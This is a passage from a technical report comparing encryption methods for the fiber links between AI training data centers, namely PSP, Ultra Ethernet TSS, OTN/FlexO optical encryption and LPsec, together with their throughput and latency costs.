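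An attacker who extracted the master key from a card could decrypt all recorded traffic that the card received under that key, not just the traffic of a single connection. The card therefore never releases the master key and replaces it from time to time.

The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* calls the master key a "device key" and describes key derivation as the protocol's main feature. Linux added PSP for TCP connections in version 6.18, released in November 2025, and NVIDIA's cards were the first to have a driver for it. This support does not cover RDMA, but Google's Falcon, a transport protocol that runs in the network card, carries RDMA traffic with PSP encryption. Broadcom (2026) lists PSP alongside MACsec and Ultra Ethernet's group keys in an overview of AI networks whose scope extends to sites 100 kilometers apart. At the IETF, an individual proposal, *Stateless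 Encryption Scheme of Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, would add a stateless method to IPsec's planned successor.

### Ultra Ethernet: keys that follow the job

Ultra Ethernet has its own form of RDMA, meant to replace RoCE in AI and scientific computing. According to *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the group behind it considered standardizing a variant of RoCE, but by January 2023 had decided to build a new protocol that combined supercomputing features with the security and congestion control of large data centers. Its Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) handles encryption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* traces the sublayer's design to IPsec and PSP.

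In TSS, a secure domain is a group of network endpoints that share one key. An operator can give each training job its own domain, so the job's traffic has the same protection whether its accelerators are in the same rack or in different states. Machines running other jobs cannot read that traffic, even if they share the same switches. The specification also allows several jobs in one domain and has a separate mode for servers with many clients. The original version from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) limits each connection to a single domain.

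A shared key saves a lot of memory. In a job with 100,000 endpoints, each card would have to store 99,999 keys if every pair had its own. Under TSS, each card stores the domain key instead. But if all the cards encrypted with that key directly, they would have to avoid choosing the same nonce. In the mode for clusters, each card therefore derives a separate key for every sender from the domain key and the sender's identifier, much as PSP derives keys from an SPI.

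The weakness is that every member of a domain trusts all the others, as heise's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* notes. If attackers extract the domain key from one card in Atlanta, they can read every packet of the job, including traffic between two machines in Wisconsin, and forge packets from any member. To remove a machine from the domain, the operator has to give all the remaining ones a new key.

Ultra Ethernet is designed for packet spraying. Switches choose each packet's path using an unencrypted value in either the UDP source port or a separate field. The layer above TSS can accept packets in any order, and it tracks their numbers and discards duplicates. TSS adds its own replay rules, including one that rejects packets from an earlier period.

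Ultra Ethernet allows an overloaded switch to trim a packet, cutting off the payload and forwarding the header so that the receiver can immediately identify what is missing. Trimming also removes the integrity tag, so the receiver cannot verify the header. An attacker who forged trimmed packets might trigger needless retransmissions but could not alter a gradient this way.

heise describes encryption as standard for every connection. However, the specification also defines packet formats without it, so an operator still has to check that TSS is on.

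The Ultra Ethernet Consortium has made small corrections to TSS since the first version. The *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list a fix to the pseudocode for building the 256-bit domain key, because the pseudocode did not match the reference implementation. A card built from the pseudocode and one built from the reference code could have derived different keys and been unable to communicate. The *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) clarify one step in constructing the nonce.

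Version 1.1 followed on October 12, 2026. The main additions reported in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026) concern short links between accelerators, smaller headers, congestion control and calculations inside switches. None of them changes TSS, but the calculations inside switches affect encryption indirectly. A switch adds up gradients from many machines so that each link carries less data. It has to read the gradients to do this, so it needs either the job's key or unencrypted traffic.

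Hardware is at an early stage. According to *Ultra Ethernet*, AMD markets its Pollara 400 card as "Ultra Ethernet ready", but that label does not mean the card can run TSS at full speed.

### IPsec, PSP and TSS compared

| | IPsec | PSP | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiver stores | A key, settings and a replay window for each security association | A master key, or two around the time of a change | A key for each domain |
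| Who shares a key | Two gateways or two machines | The two ends of one connection | All members of the domain |
| RDMA | Any kind that travels in IP packets, including RoCE | Google's Falcon; Linux support began with TCP only | Ultra Ethernet's own RDMA |
| Use of parallel paths | One path per tunnel, unless the operator adds tunnels | Different connections can take different paths | Packets of one connection can take different paths |

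For a training run that already uses RoCE, IPsec is the easiest of the three to add because the gateways can encrypt the traffic without any change to the servers. Moving to TSS means replacing the network cards and the transport protocol. With IPsec, however, the gateways would have to handle all the traffic between the sites, while encryption in the cards divides the work among thousands of devices.

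Encryption in the cards also leaves each machine's IP address readable on the fiber. An eavesdropper could use the addresses to work out how many machines take part in a job and which ones exchange data. An operator can prevent this by adding MACsec on the link between the sites, which encrypts the IP headers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and TSS as a general practice. The article promotes Rambus, which sells designs for all three, but the visible addresses are a good reason to use at least two layers of encryption.

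## How does encryption in the optical equipment work?

A transponder can encrypt everything on a wavelength just before turning it into light. It encrypts a continuous stream of bits, regardless of where packets begin and end, whereas MACsec and IPsec encrypt one packet at a time. Most products do this within the Optical Transport Network (OTN), a set of standards from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecommunications standards body, for sending data over fiber. Some researchers have instead tried to conceal the light signal itself, but much less evidence supports this approach.

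### The OTN frame

OTN equipment sends data in frames of a fixed size. ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) describes the basic frame as four rows of 4,080 bytes, each divided as follows:

| Part | Bytes per row | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 16 | Marks the start of the frame, identifies the connection and reports faults |
| Payload | 3,808 | Carries the client's data, such as Ethernet traffic |
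| Error correction | 256 | Lets the receiver repair bits that noise has changed |

At 100 gigabits per second, a new frame starts about every 1.2 microseconds. The transponder builds an encrypted frame in this order:

1. It places the client's data in the payload and fills any gaps.
2. It encrypts the payload with AES-256, which is AES with a 256-bit key.
3. It writes the integrity tag into overhead bytes.
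4. It calculates the error-correction bytes from the result and adds them at the end.

The transponder also scrambles the frame with a fixed pattern, which breaks up long runs of identical bits so that the receiver can stay synchronized with the signal. The pattern is public, so scrambling provides no secrecy.

The receiver corrects errors before checking the tag and decrypting, because a single wrong bit makes the tag check fail. If noise changes one bit in a thousand, each payload arrives with about 120 errors, and a receiver that checked tags first would reject every frame.

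### What the encryption hides

The encrypted payload contains all the packet headers, including MAC and IP addresses, so an eavesdropper can't tell where one packet ends and the next begins. The transponder also hides the timing of traffic, including bursts of gradient synchronization, by sending frames at a constant rate and filling idle time with meaningless data that looks the same as real traffic after encryption. MACsec's privacy channel needs extra padding to achieve this, but OTN equipment fills its frames anyway.

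The method leaves the overhead readable. This overhead identifies the two ends of the connection, reports alarms and includes channels for management messages, which the operator has to encrypt separately. An eavesdropper can also count the active wavelengths and estimate the link's capacity. *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption?*, a blog post by Banz for the vendor Adva Network Security, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that the method conceals all metadata.

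Encryption does not reduce the client's bandwidth. AES-GCM ciphertext is the same length as the original data, and the authentication tag goes into bytes that every frame already has. Overhead and error correction use 6.7 percent of the basic frame whether or not the operator turns on encryption. Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* (2017) puts the added delay at under 180 nanoseconds.

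The payload can hold any protocol. Examples in *“In-flight” Encryption in Service Provider Networks*, a white paper from Microsemi, which sold OTN chips, include Fibre Channel, which connects storage systems, and InfiniBand, which connects machines in many GPU clusters. MACsec handles only Ethernet and IPsec only IP, so neither can encrypt these protocols directly.

### Early products and their own formats

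Vendors sold OTN encryption before ITU-T standardized it, so they had to choose where to put the authentication tag. Microsemi's diagram puts it in eight reserved bytes of the overhead. A full AES-GCM tag is 16 bytes long, so a product that uses only these bytes has to shorten the tag or spread it over several frames. ITU-T forbids vendors from using reserved bytes for proprietary features, because a later standard may give them another purpose. Nokia's *Key synchronization for end-to-end ODU service encryption* warned that such products might not work with other equipment.

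The cipher mode also varied. Electronic Design mentions chips that support both GCM and counter mode (CTR). CTR encrypts the same way as GCM but adds no integrity tag, so buyers can't tell from "AES-256" on a data sheet whether a product detects tampering.

### FlexO and its security standard

For speeds above 100 gigabits per second, ITU-T developed Flexible OTN, or FlexO. FlexO combines several 100-gigabit streams into one faster signal, so an 800-gigabit signal contains eight. FlexO's encryption standard, FlexOsec, appeared in ITU-T's *Flexible OTN short-reach interfaces* (2020) and uses AES-256 in GCM mode.

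TTC's *Flexible OTN common elements* (2025), the Japanese edition of the standard, gives the size of each part of a FlexO frame, and ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) shows which parts the encryption covers:

| Part | Bits | Contents | Encrypted? | Covered by the tag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment field | 480 | Pattern that marks the start of the frame | No | No |
| Extended overhead | 480 | Security fields and messages for regenerators | No | In part |
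| Basic overhead | 320 | Status, payload type and management messages | No | Yes |
| Payload | 656,640 | Client data | Yes | Yes |

The transponder adds the error-correction bits after encryption, outside this frame. Besides the tag, the security fields in ITU-T's *Flexible OTN common elements* (2024) include a frame number, an index that identifies the key, a code for the cipher and a channel for key exchange messages.

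Large, fixed-size frames are easier for the hardware to process. An 800-gigabit signal contains about 1.2 million FlexO frames per second across its eight streams, while a MACsec port at that speed may have to process 1.19 billion Ethernet frames per second. The transponder encrypts each 100-gigabit stream separately, so a designer can use eight identical encryption circuits. The *100 Gbit/s AES-GCM OTNsec FlexOsec Product Brief* (2026) describes one such circuit, which Altera sells for its programmable chips.

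ITU-T is still revising FlexO. The fourth edition of *Flexible OTN common elements* (2026), which entered the approval process on July 10, 2026, adds 1.6-terabit Ethernet.

### Can two vendors' transponders work together?

FlexOsec specifies the format of the encrypted frame but not how the two ends agree on a key, which ITU-T leaves to the network operator. Equipment from two vendors could therefore implement the format correctly and still fail to start an encrypted connection, because neither end can interpret the other's key exchange messages. An operator should expect to buy both ends from one vendor unless the vendors have tested their products together.

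The fastest transponders tend to come in matched pairs even without encryption. *Optics In and Around the Data Center* (Gareau, 2026) divides Ciena's products into proprietary high-performance transponders and interoperable pluggable modules, which perform less well but use less power. Gareau works for Ciena and edits ITU-T's FlexO standards.

Pluggable modules from different vendors can exchange unencrypted data because they follow specifications from OIF, an industry group for optical networking. Semiconductor Today's *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA* (2026) reported the newest specification, for 1.6-terabit links of up to 120 kilometers. OIF borrowed the FlexO frame for these modules but did not adopt FlexOsec. OIF (2026) confirmed in June that encryption was outside the scope of its 1.6-terabit specifications and started work on a white paper about MACsec in the modules.

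Cheng, Wang and Li (2025), three engineers at China Mobile, presented another solution to an IEEE 802 discussion group. *Follow-up Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Datacenter interconnection* proposes encrypting the bit stream inside coherent Ethernet modules and putting the security information in unused padding. It cites FlexOsec as a precedent. The engineers mainly argue that an operator could add encryption by swapping modules instead of replacing routers that lack MACsec, and would save MACsec's extra bytes. Avoiding router replacement is the stronger reason, since the byte savings are small for training traffic, where 32 bytes is under one percent of a 4-kilobyte packet. Like FlexOsec, the scheme would need a shared method of key agreement before modules from different vendors could work together.

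### Products up to 1.6 terabits per second

Ciena advertises the highest encryption speed, 1.6 terabits per second on one wavelength. Paulina Gomez of Ciena describes its WaveLogic 6 Extreme as the only product that does this, using AES-256-GCM. An earlier model encrypts 800 gigabits per second. According to Gomez, encryption is always on, so an operator cannot leave it off by mistake. This avoids a weakness of MACsec and Ultra Ethernet, which both allow unencrypted operation.

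Gomez also says the equipment changes its session key every second. At full speed, each key protects 200 gigabytes in each direction, so sending the 2-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model uses ten keys. An attacker who obtained only one session key would be able to decrypt a tenth of the weights.

Vendors also point to government approvals. Gomez lists Level 2 certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, but does not name the certified model. Banz reports that Germany's information security agency has approved Adva's equipment for data classified up to EU and NATO Confidential. These approvals usually apply to specific hardware and software versions, so a buyer has to check that they cover the exact product.

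All these speeds and features are vendors' statements, not results of independent tests.

### Amplifiers, regenerators and leased wavelengths

Like amplifiers, regenerators can work without a key, because they can recover the bits without decrypting them. In the basic OTN frame, a regenerator removes the error-correction bytes, repairs the frame and calculates new error-correction bytes. It can do this on ciphertext because error correction is the outermost layer. A FlexO regenerator likewise passes the payload through and changes only its own part of the overhead, which is presumably why the integrity tag covers only part of the extended overhead.

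ITU-T intends FlexOsec for single links and lists OTN switches and regenerators among the devices these links connect. A device at the end of a FlexOsec link decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link, so the data is readable inside the device, as it is inside a router that uses MACsec. The operator of a route from Atlanta to Wisconsin therefore needs to know whether the equipment in each regenerator hut ends the link or passes the encrypted frame through.

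Products that encrypt only the payload of the basic OTN frame avoid this problem, because OTN switches can forward the payload without opening it. Electronic Design describes how separately encrypted streams from several customers can share one wavelength and take different routes through a carrier's network, with each stream decrypted only at its far end.

A company that leases a wavelength instead of dark fiber may not control the encryption, because the carrier often supplies the transponders and the company hands over unencrypted Ethernet. Gomez suggests that carriers sell encryption as a service, with customers having more control over their security certificates. This protects the traffic from someone tapping the fiber, but the data is still readable inside the carrier's device. A company that does not trust the carrier has to encrypt the data before handing it over, for example with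 MACsec in its own router.

### Hiding the signal in noise

Anyone who taps an ordinary encrypted wavelength can record the ciphertext perfectly. Spectral phase encoding aims to prevent this. In *Photonic Layer Security in High-Speed Optical Communications*, Sadot, Attia and colleagues (2025) spread a signal over several terahertz of spectrum, far more than it needs, and made it weaker than the surrounding noise. They sent live client data over 80 kilometers of standard fiber, using 100-gigabit and 200-gigabit signals, while the secret key changed continuously.

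The method starts with a laser that emits many evenly spaced colors whose phases stay fixed relative to one another. The transmitter puts the same data on every color, then shifts the phase of each color by a secret amount. This set of shifts is the key. The receiver reverses the shifts and adds the copies together.

A simplified calculation shows why the key matters. Suppose there are N copies, each with amplitude s. The transmitter shifts copy k by θₖ, and the receiver shifts it back by φₖ. The combined signal is:

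R = s · [exp(i(θ₁ − φ₁)) + … + exp(i(θ_N − φ_N))]

With the right key, every term in the brackets equals 1 and the amplitude becomes N·s. Signal power grows by a factor of N², while noise power grows only by N because the noise in each copy is independent. With 100 copies, a signal with a tenth of the noise's power ends up with ten times the noise's power. With random wrong shifts, the copies largely cancel, so signal power grows on average only by N, like the noise, and the signal stays weaker than the noise.

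An eavesdropper without the key would have to record the amplitude and phase of the light across the whole band and search for the key later. Recording both polarizations of a 2-terahertz band at 8 bits per sample would produce about 8 terabytes per second. A 2-terabyte model takes 80 seconds to send at 200 gigabits per second, so the recording would fill 640 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the ciphertext of the same model sent over an ordinary AES link.

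Sadot and colleagues argue that such a recording is impossible, so an attacker would have nothing to decrypt later, even with a quantum computer. Their working link does not prove this. The light contains enough information for the intended receiver to recover the data, so the protection depends on how well an eavesdropper can record the light. An attacker might divide the band among many synchronized receivers, and recording equipment improves over time. The designers of AES, by contrast, assumed that attackers would have all the ciphertext, and cryptographers have tried publicly to break it under that condition since before it became a US standard in 2001.

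The method also has practical drawbacks for AI data centers. The demonstration used two terahertz of spectrum to carry 200 gigabits per second, while the same spectrum has room for a dozen or more 800-gigabit wavelengths. A regenerator would need the key to recover the bits from noise. Phase encoding also produces no integrity tag. Encrypting the data with AES-GCM first would add the tag and a second layer of secrecy, so a successful recording would still contain only ciphertext.

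### LPsec: scrambling the symbols

LPsec (LightPath Security) hides the data but does not try to prevent anyone from recording the signal. *Scenarios for Optical Encryption Using Quantum Keys* (Velasco, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes two ciphers inside the transponder. The first XORs the data with a keystream, as AES-GCM does, but takes the keystream from a pseudorandom number generator instead of AES. The second changes how bits are encoded in the light. In the common 16-QAM format, each symbol is one of 16 combinations of amplitude and phase and represents four bits. LPsec secretly reshuffles which four bits each combination represents.

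An eavesdropper can record these symbols with an ordinary coherent receiver but then has to undo both ciphers. There are 16!, or about 2⁴⁴, ways to assign the 16 symbols. Velasco and colleagues add these 44 bits to a 256-bit key, for a total of 300, and conclude that trying every key would be impractical.

A large number of possible keys offers no protection if an attacker can calculate the right one. The design calls for a cryptographically secure generator, but for illustration Velasco and colleagues assume keys from Xoshiro256+, a fast generator built for simulations. The lowest bit of each Xoshiro256+ output is an XOR of bits from the generator's 256-bit internal state. An attacker who learns 256 consecutive outputs, or 2 kilobytes, can solve for that state and predict every later output. Reshuffling the symbols would add little protection, since ordinary computers can search 2⁴⁴ possibilities.

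Velasco and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses in the original LPsec. Its keys are not truly random, and it encrypts each new key with the previous one, so an attacker who finds one key can recover all later ones. They propose quantum sources of keys and post-quantum key exchange as remedies. They also limit each key's lifetime to about a second. Neither cipher produces an integrity tag.

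A testing laboratory can check an AES product against a published standard with known inputs and outputs, but LPsec has no such standard. A designer could use AES in counter mode as LPsec's generator, which would remove the doubt about the keystream. The result would closely resemble ordinary OTN encryption, with symbol reshuffling as an extra layer.

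## What does encryption cost a training run in throughput and time?

Encrypting in hardware takes up roughly one percent or less of a training run's link capacity and adds a delay far shorter than the time the light spends in the fiber. It also requires equipment and power. Software encryption is too slow for links of this size.

### Lost capacity

A MACsec engine running at line rate uses the port's full capacity, but some of the bytes it sends are security and integrity tags. An 800-gigabit port can send 24.3 million 4,096-byte frames per second without encryption and 24.1 million with MACsec, which adds 32 bytes to each frame. Extreme Networks' *Limitations* warns switch owners about this loss of throughput.

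The share of capacity lost on a full link is:

loss = added bytes ÷ (frame size + 20 + added bytes)

The 20 bytes are the start marker and gap that accompany every Ethernet frame. PSP adds 40 bytes: an 8-byte UDP header, a 16-byte PSP header and a 16-byte integrity tag. An IPsec tunnel over IPv4 adds 54 bytes at each of the sizes below, and optical encryption adds none.

| Frame size before encryption | Optical | MACsec | PSP | IPsec tunnel |
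|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0% | 27.6% | 32.3% | 39.1% |
| 1,500 bytes | 0% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 9,000 bytes | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Electronic Design argues for optical encryption by saying that encryption at layer 2 or 3 takes up more than 20 percent of a fiber's bandwidth. By the formula above, MACsec's loss exceeds 20 percent only for frames shorter than 108 bytes, and IPsec's only below 196 bytes. Gradients mostly travel in packets of about 4 kilobytes, so the 4,096-byte row applies. If WhiteFiber used MACsec on its 136-terabit link, the tags would take up about 1 terabit per second. At 800 gigabits per wavelength, the link would need 170 wavelengths, and the tags would fill slightly more than one of them.

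### Added delay

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so it takes 415 microseconds to cross WhiteFiber's 83 kilometers and 5,500 microseconds to cross the roughly 1,100 kilometers between Atlanta and Wisconsin. In every published figure, hardware encryption adds less than a microsecond of delay, but few of those figures come from independent tests.

The most precise measurement comes from *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a research project that built an RDMA network card from a programmable chip. The researchers placed an AES circuit directly in the data path and tested the card on a 100-gigabit network. The cipher alone took 10 clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds. Waiting for the integrity tag at the end of a 4,096-byte packet takes another 328 nanoseconds at 100 gigabits per second, or 41 nanoseconds at 800.

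Rambus says MACsec adds tens to hundreds of nanoseconds of latency. Keysight (2021), which sells network test equipment, tried three MACsec devices from large manufacturers and found that encryption delayed long frames more than short ones on all three, but it published no figures. Waiting for the authentication tag could explain this, since the tag comes at the end of the frame and long frames take longer to arrive. In a reply to Vaidya (2023), *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?*, Microsoft employee Silvia Wibowo wrote that Azure encrypts customer traffic between data centers with MACsec by default and with "no measurable link latency increase". Wibowo gave no measurements and did not say whether this applies to the network between the Fairwater sites.

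Software IPsec takes much longer. In *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication*, Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues (2026) simulated a 5G network on one computer and sent 20,000 test messages of 1,024 bytes each. IPsec added about 60 microseconds in each direction. The result was nearly the same for six combinations of algorithms, which suggests that the operating system's packet handling took most of the time. Michaelides and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found MACsec had a negligible effect on delay on a 5G link.

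| Type of encryption | Added delay | Fiber with the same delay | Share of fiber delay at 83 km | Share of fiber delay at 1,100 km | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES circuit in a network card | 25 ns | 5 m | 0.006% | 0.0005% | Research measurement |
| Optical (OTN) | Under 180 ns | 36 m | 0.04% | 0.003% | Trade article, no test described |
| MACsec hardware, taken as 500 ns | Tens to hundreds of ns | 100 m | 0.12% | 0.009% | Vendor estimate |
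| IPsec software | 60 µs | 12 km | 14% | 1.1% | Research measurement |

Some older publications give much longer delays for IPsec. *Physical Layer Encryption for Industrial Ethernet in Gigabit Optical Links* (Pérez-Resa, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues, 2024), first submitted in 2018, puts the usual delay in the range of milliseconds. The recent measurements do not support this figure for an ordinary modern processor, let alone for encryption hardware.

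Haim puts the round-trip delay on WhiteFiber's link at 0.9 milliseconds, of which 0.83 milliseconds is the time light takes to travel there and back. The equipment therefore adds about 70 microseconds. Software IPsec would add another 120 microseconds, more than all the other equipment combined.

### Example: exchanging 2 terabytes

Suppose two sites 1,100 kilometers apart train a model with one trillion parameters. After each step, each site sends the other its 2-terabyte gradient, which uses 16 bits per parameter. Without encryption, the link can deliver 10 terabits of gradient data per second in each direction, so sending the gradient takes 1.6 seconds. In this example, the data travels in 4,096-byte frames, no packets are lost, and MACsec encryption and decryption together add 1 microsecond.

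MACsec lengthens each frame by 0.78 percent, from 4,116 to 4,148 bytes including the start marker and gap, so the exchange takes 12.4 milliseconds longer. The cipher adds its 1 microsecond delay to the exchange only once, because the hardware processes many packets at the same time and sends them out as fast as they arrive.

The table also shows two ways 1,000 exchanges might have to happen in sequence. In the first, the sites complete 1,000 training steps and exchange 2 terabytes after each. In the second, they split a single 2-terabyte exchange into 1,000 pieces, and each has to arrive before the next can leave.

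| | One exchange | 1,000 full exchanges | One exchange in 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the gradient | 1.6 s | 1,600 s | 1.6 s |
| Fiber delay | 5.5 ms | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |
| MACsec's extra bytes | 12.4 ms | 12.4 s | 12.4 ms |
| Encryption delay | 1 µs | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Total | 1.618 s | 1,617.9 s | 7.11 s |

In all three cases, the extra bytes add more time than the encryption delay does. The delay would add more only if the sites split the exchange into more than about 12,400 sequential pieces, and the run would then spend 68 seconds waiting for light to cross the fiber. An engineer who wants to speed up such an exchange should therefore reduce the number of pieces before trying to speed up the cipher.

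The extra bytes from a hardware IPsec tunnel would add 21 milliseconds to each full exchange instead of 12.4. Optical encryption would add only its own delay.

### How the training method changes the cost

The effect on the training run depends on what the accelerators do during an exchange. If they compute for 10 seconds and then wait for the gradients, MACsec lengthens each cycle by about 0.11 percent. In a run with 100,000 accelerators, this is equivalent to losing 107 of them.

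Methods such as DiLoCo reduce MACsec's share of training time because the sites exchange data less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, that share falls to about 0.001 percent. But the operator may rent a smaller link because there is less traffic. With a hundredth of the capacity, each exchange takes 160 seconds, MACsec adds 1.24 seconds, and its share of training time returns to 0.11 percent.

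Another approach keeps the accelerators busy while data is in transit. *CrossPipe* (2025) argues that pipeline parallelism is the most practical way to train across data centers. Each site holds some of the model's layers and sends its intermediate results for each small batch of training data to the site with the next layers. CrossPipe models the link's delay and bandwidth to plan when each site should process each batch. It can also schedule gradient exchanges to overlap with computation.

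Extra bytes matter less in this arrangement because each transfer is small. Suppose one batch contains 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), and the model represents each token with 16,384 numbers of 16 bits. The batch's intermediate results take up 134 megabytes, which cross the 10-terabit link in 107 microseconds. MACsec's bytes add 0.8 microseconds and the assumed encryption delay adds 1 microsecond. The fiber delay is 5,500 microseconds, so a schedule that hides it can easily hide the other delays.

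In *GeoPipe*, Zhang (2025) tested overlapping computation with communication on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, in data centers connected by an optical network that carried RDMA without packet loss. The overlap cut the share of time that accelerators were idle by up to 79 percent, and Zhang reports that traffic between the sites effectively stopped slowing the training. In such a system, hardware encryption would not slow training unless the link was already almost full.

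### Tests of encryption hardware

*First Demonstration of 200 Gbps Regime Line-Rate Quantum-Secure MACsec Optical Links* (Cano Aguilera, Rubio Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested MACsec on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and encryption circuits. The researchers connected two servers through a switch in a laboratory and measured throughput without encryption, with MACsec running in the servers' Linux software, and with MACsec running on the cards. Three of the six authors list NVIDIA as an affiliation, so the test was not independent.

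| Packet size | No encryption | MACsec in software | MACsec in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Below the link's capacity | 0.3 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s |
| About 1,000 bytes | 200 Gbit/s | 5 Gbit/s | 93.4 Gbit/s |
| Over 8,000 bytes | 200 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s | 196 Gbit/s |

The card reached the title's "line-rate" only in the last row, because it could not keep up with smaller packets. With 1,000-byte packets, MACsec's extra bytes account for a loss of only 3 percent, so most of the drop to 93.4 gigabits per second must come from handling each packet. The card was processing about 12 million packets per second at that size. If that was its limit, it could still fill the link with 4-kilobyte packets. RoCE BALBOA, however, concludes from its own early tests and published work that BlueField cards could not use their full bandwidth with the built-in encryption.

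*100 Gbps Quantum-safe IPsec VPN Tunnels over 46 km Deployed Fiber* (Alia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of IPsec between two JPMorgan Chase data centers in Singapore. The authors work for the bank, which used the equipment but did not make it. Fortinet firewalls encrypted the traffic with AES-256-GCM, and a Fortinet traffic generator kept the 100-gigabit circuit full for 24 hours. One tunnel carried about 80 gigabits per second, and twelve tunnels together carried 99.62. The packets averaged roughly 8,200 bytes, so IPsec's extra bytes explain less than one percentage point of the single tunnel's shortfall. The firewall evidently could not process one tunnel at the full rate, even with large packets.

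Keysight's tests show why a buyer should check small and mixed frame sizes as well. One of the three devices wrongly padded 64-byte frames to 96 bytes, which caused it to drop packets. The same device lost about 24 percent of traffic with mixed frame sizes. These were early products, and Keysight has a commercial interest in finding faults that its instruments can detect.

### Why software encryption falls short

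In the BlueField-3 experiment, software MACsec reached 6.5 percent of the link's capacity, even with the largest packets. In the RoCE BALBOA project, a 16-core server processor did somewhat better, encrypting about 29 gigabits per second when it received gigabyte-sized blocks. That rate was low partly because of the way the test program triggered the encryption. At that rate, a 10-terabit link would need about 350 such processors at each end.

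Adding processor cores does not always help. *Benchmarking tunnel and encryption methodologies in cloud environments* (2022) found that software encryption cut throughput about tenfold between physical servers. Parallel connections brought little improvement, possibly because IPsec ran on a single processor core. IPsec added 40 microseconds of delay, close to the figure from Michaelides and colleagues.

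*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) collects similar comparisons. In one study, moving IPsec into a BlueField card made it ten times as fast. In another, a card with a programmable chip raised throughput about 19-fold for 64-byte packets and 483-fold for 1,500-byte packets.

A fast switch is still slow at encryption if it lacks circuits for it. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) programmed a Tofino switch to encrypt RDMA packets using lookup tables. Each pass through the switch performs one of the ten rounds of AES-128 on one 16-byte block, so a 128-byte payload needs 80 passes and a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560. Throughput peaked at 1.9 gigabits per second, and the switch was already dropping many packets when payloads reached 256 bytes.

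The Tofino design also provides much less protection. It encrypts each block separately without a nonce, so identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext, and it adds no integrity tag. Bångsbo and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say it is not meant to stop tampering or replay.

### Packets over the size limit

Encryption makes packets longer, so a 9,000-byte packet from a server no longer fits on a link whose maximum packet size is 9,000 bytes. A MACsec port or switch may drop it, while an IPsec gateway may split it into two packets that the far end has to reassemble. The operator can prevent this by raising the limit on the link or lowering it in the servers.

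RDMA packets usually still fit after encryption, since a 4,096-byte payload with its headers is well under 9,000 bytes. But if the encrypted packet exceeds the size limit of a carrier's equipment, the servers have to use the next smaller RDMA payload, 2,048 bytes. That doubles the number of packets and raises the throughput lost to MACsec from 0.8 to 1.5 percent.

### Buffers, pause frames and lost packets

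If a separate encryptor's input and output ports have the same speed, a full input produces more encrypted traffic than the output can carry, because encryption adds tags to each frame. With 4,096-byte frames on an 800-gigabit link, the excess builds up at 0.77 gigabytes per second, so a 1.6-second burst leaves more than 1.2 gigabytes waiting. The encryptor has to store this data, drop packets or signal the sender to slow down. A router that encrypts in its own port can avoid the problem by leaving room for the tags when it schedules packets.

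Encryption can make packets wait much longer on a nearly full link. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) treats its effect on queues as negligible, which is reasonable for a lightly used link. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals, the average time a packet spends at a port is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − load). If 4,096-byte frames fill 99 percent of a link, MACsec raises the load to 99.8 percent and more than quadruples that time. Training bursts are not random, so the figure would differ, but the operator should leave some capacity free before turning on encryption.

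WhiteFiber's switches manage bursts with Explicit Congestion Notification, which marks packets so that their senders slow down, and priority-based flow control, which sends pause frames that stop one class of traffic. After a switch sends a pause frame, it still has to store the data that arrives before the pause takes effect. An 800-gigabit port needs about 1 megabyte of buffer per kilometer of fiber, or 83 megabytes for WhiteFiber's 83 kilometers and 1.1 gigabytes for 1,100 kilometers. Hardware encryption with a microsecond of delay in each direction adds 0.2 megabytes. Software IPsec would add 12 megabytes, enough to overflow a buffer sized only for the fiber.

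Encryption can also interfere with the signals that control congestion. Ethernet hardware traditionally handles pause frames below MACsec, so they cross the fiber without encryption or an integrity tag. An attacker who had inserted equipment into the fiber could forge them and stall the run. With an IPsec tunnel, routers put their congestion marks on the outer IP header, and the far gateway has to copy each mark to the original packet. Otherwise, the senders get no signal to slow down.

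Some proposals for long-distance RDMA add devices to the path. *MatchRDMA* (2026), for example, divides the connection into segments. If the devices between segments need to read RDMA headers, the operator has to encrypt each segment separately or leave those headers readable. IPsec in the servers' network cards would hide the headers from these devices.

Packet loss can reduce throughput far more than the bytes that encryption adds. Alia and colleagues counted fewer than 20,000 dropped packets out of 131 billion, but didn't trace the cause. At that rate, an 800-gigabit port sending 4-kilobyte packets would lose up to four per second. Older RDMA cards resend everything from the missing packet onward. Over 1,100 kilometers, each loss would then waste about 11 milliseconds of sending time, so a single connection filling the port could lose around 4 percent of its throughput. Newer cards that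 resend only the missing packets avoid most of this slowdown.

### Jitter

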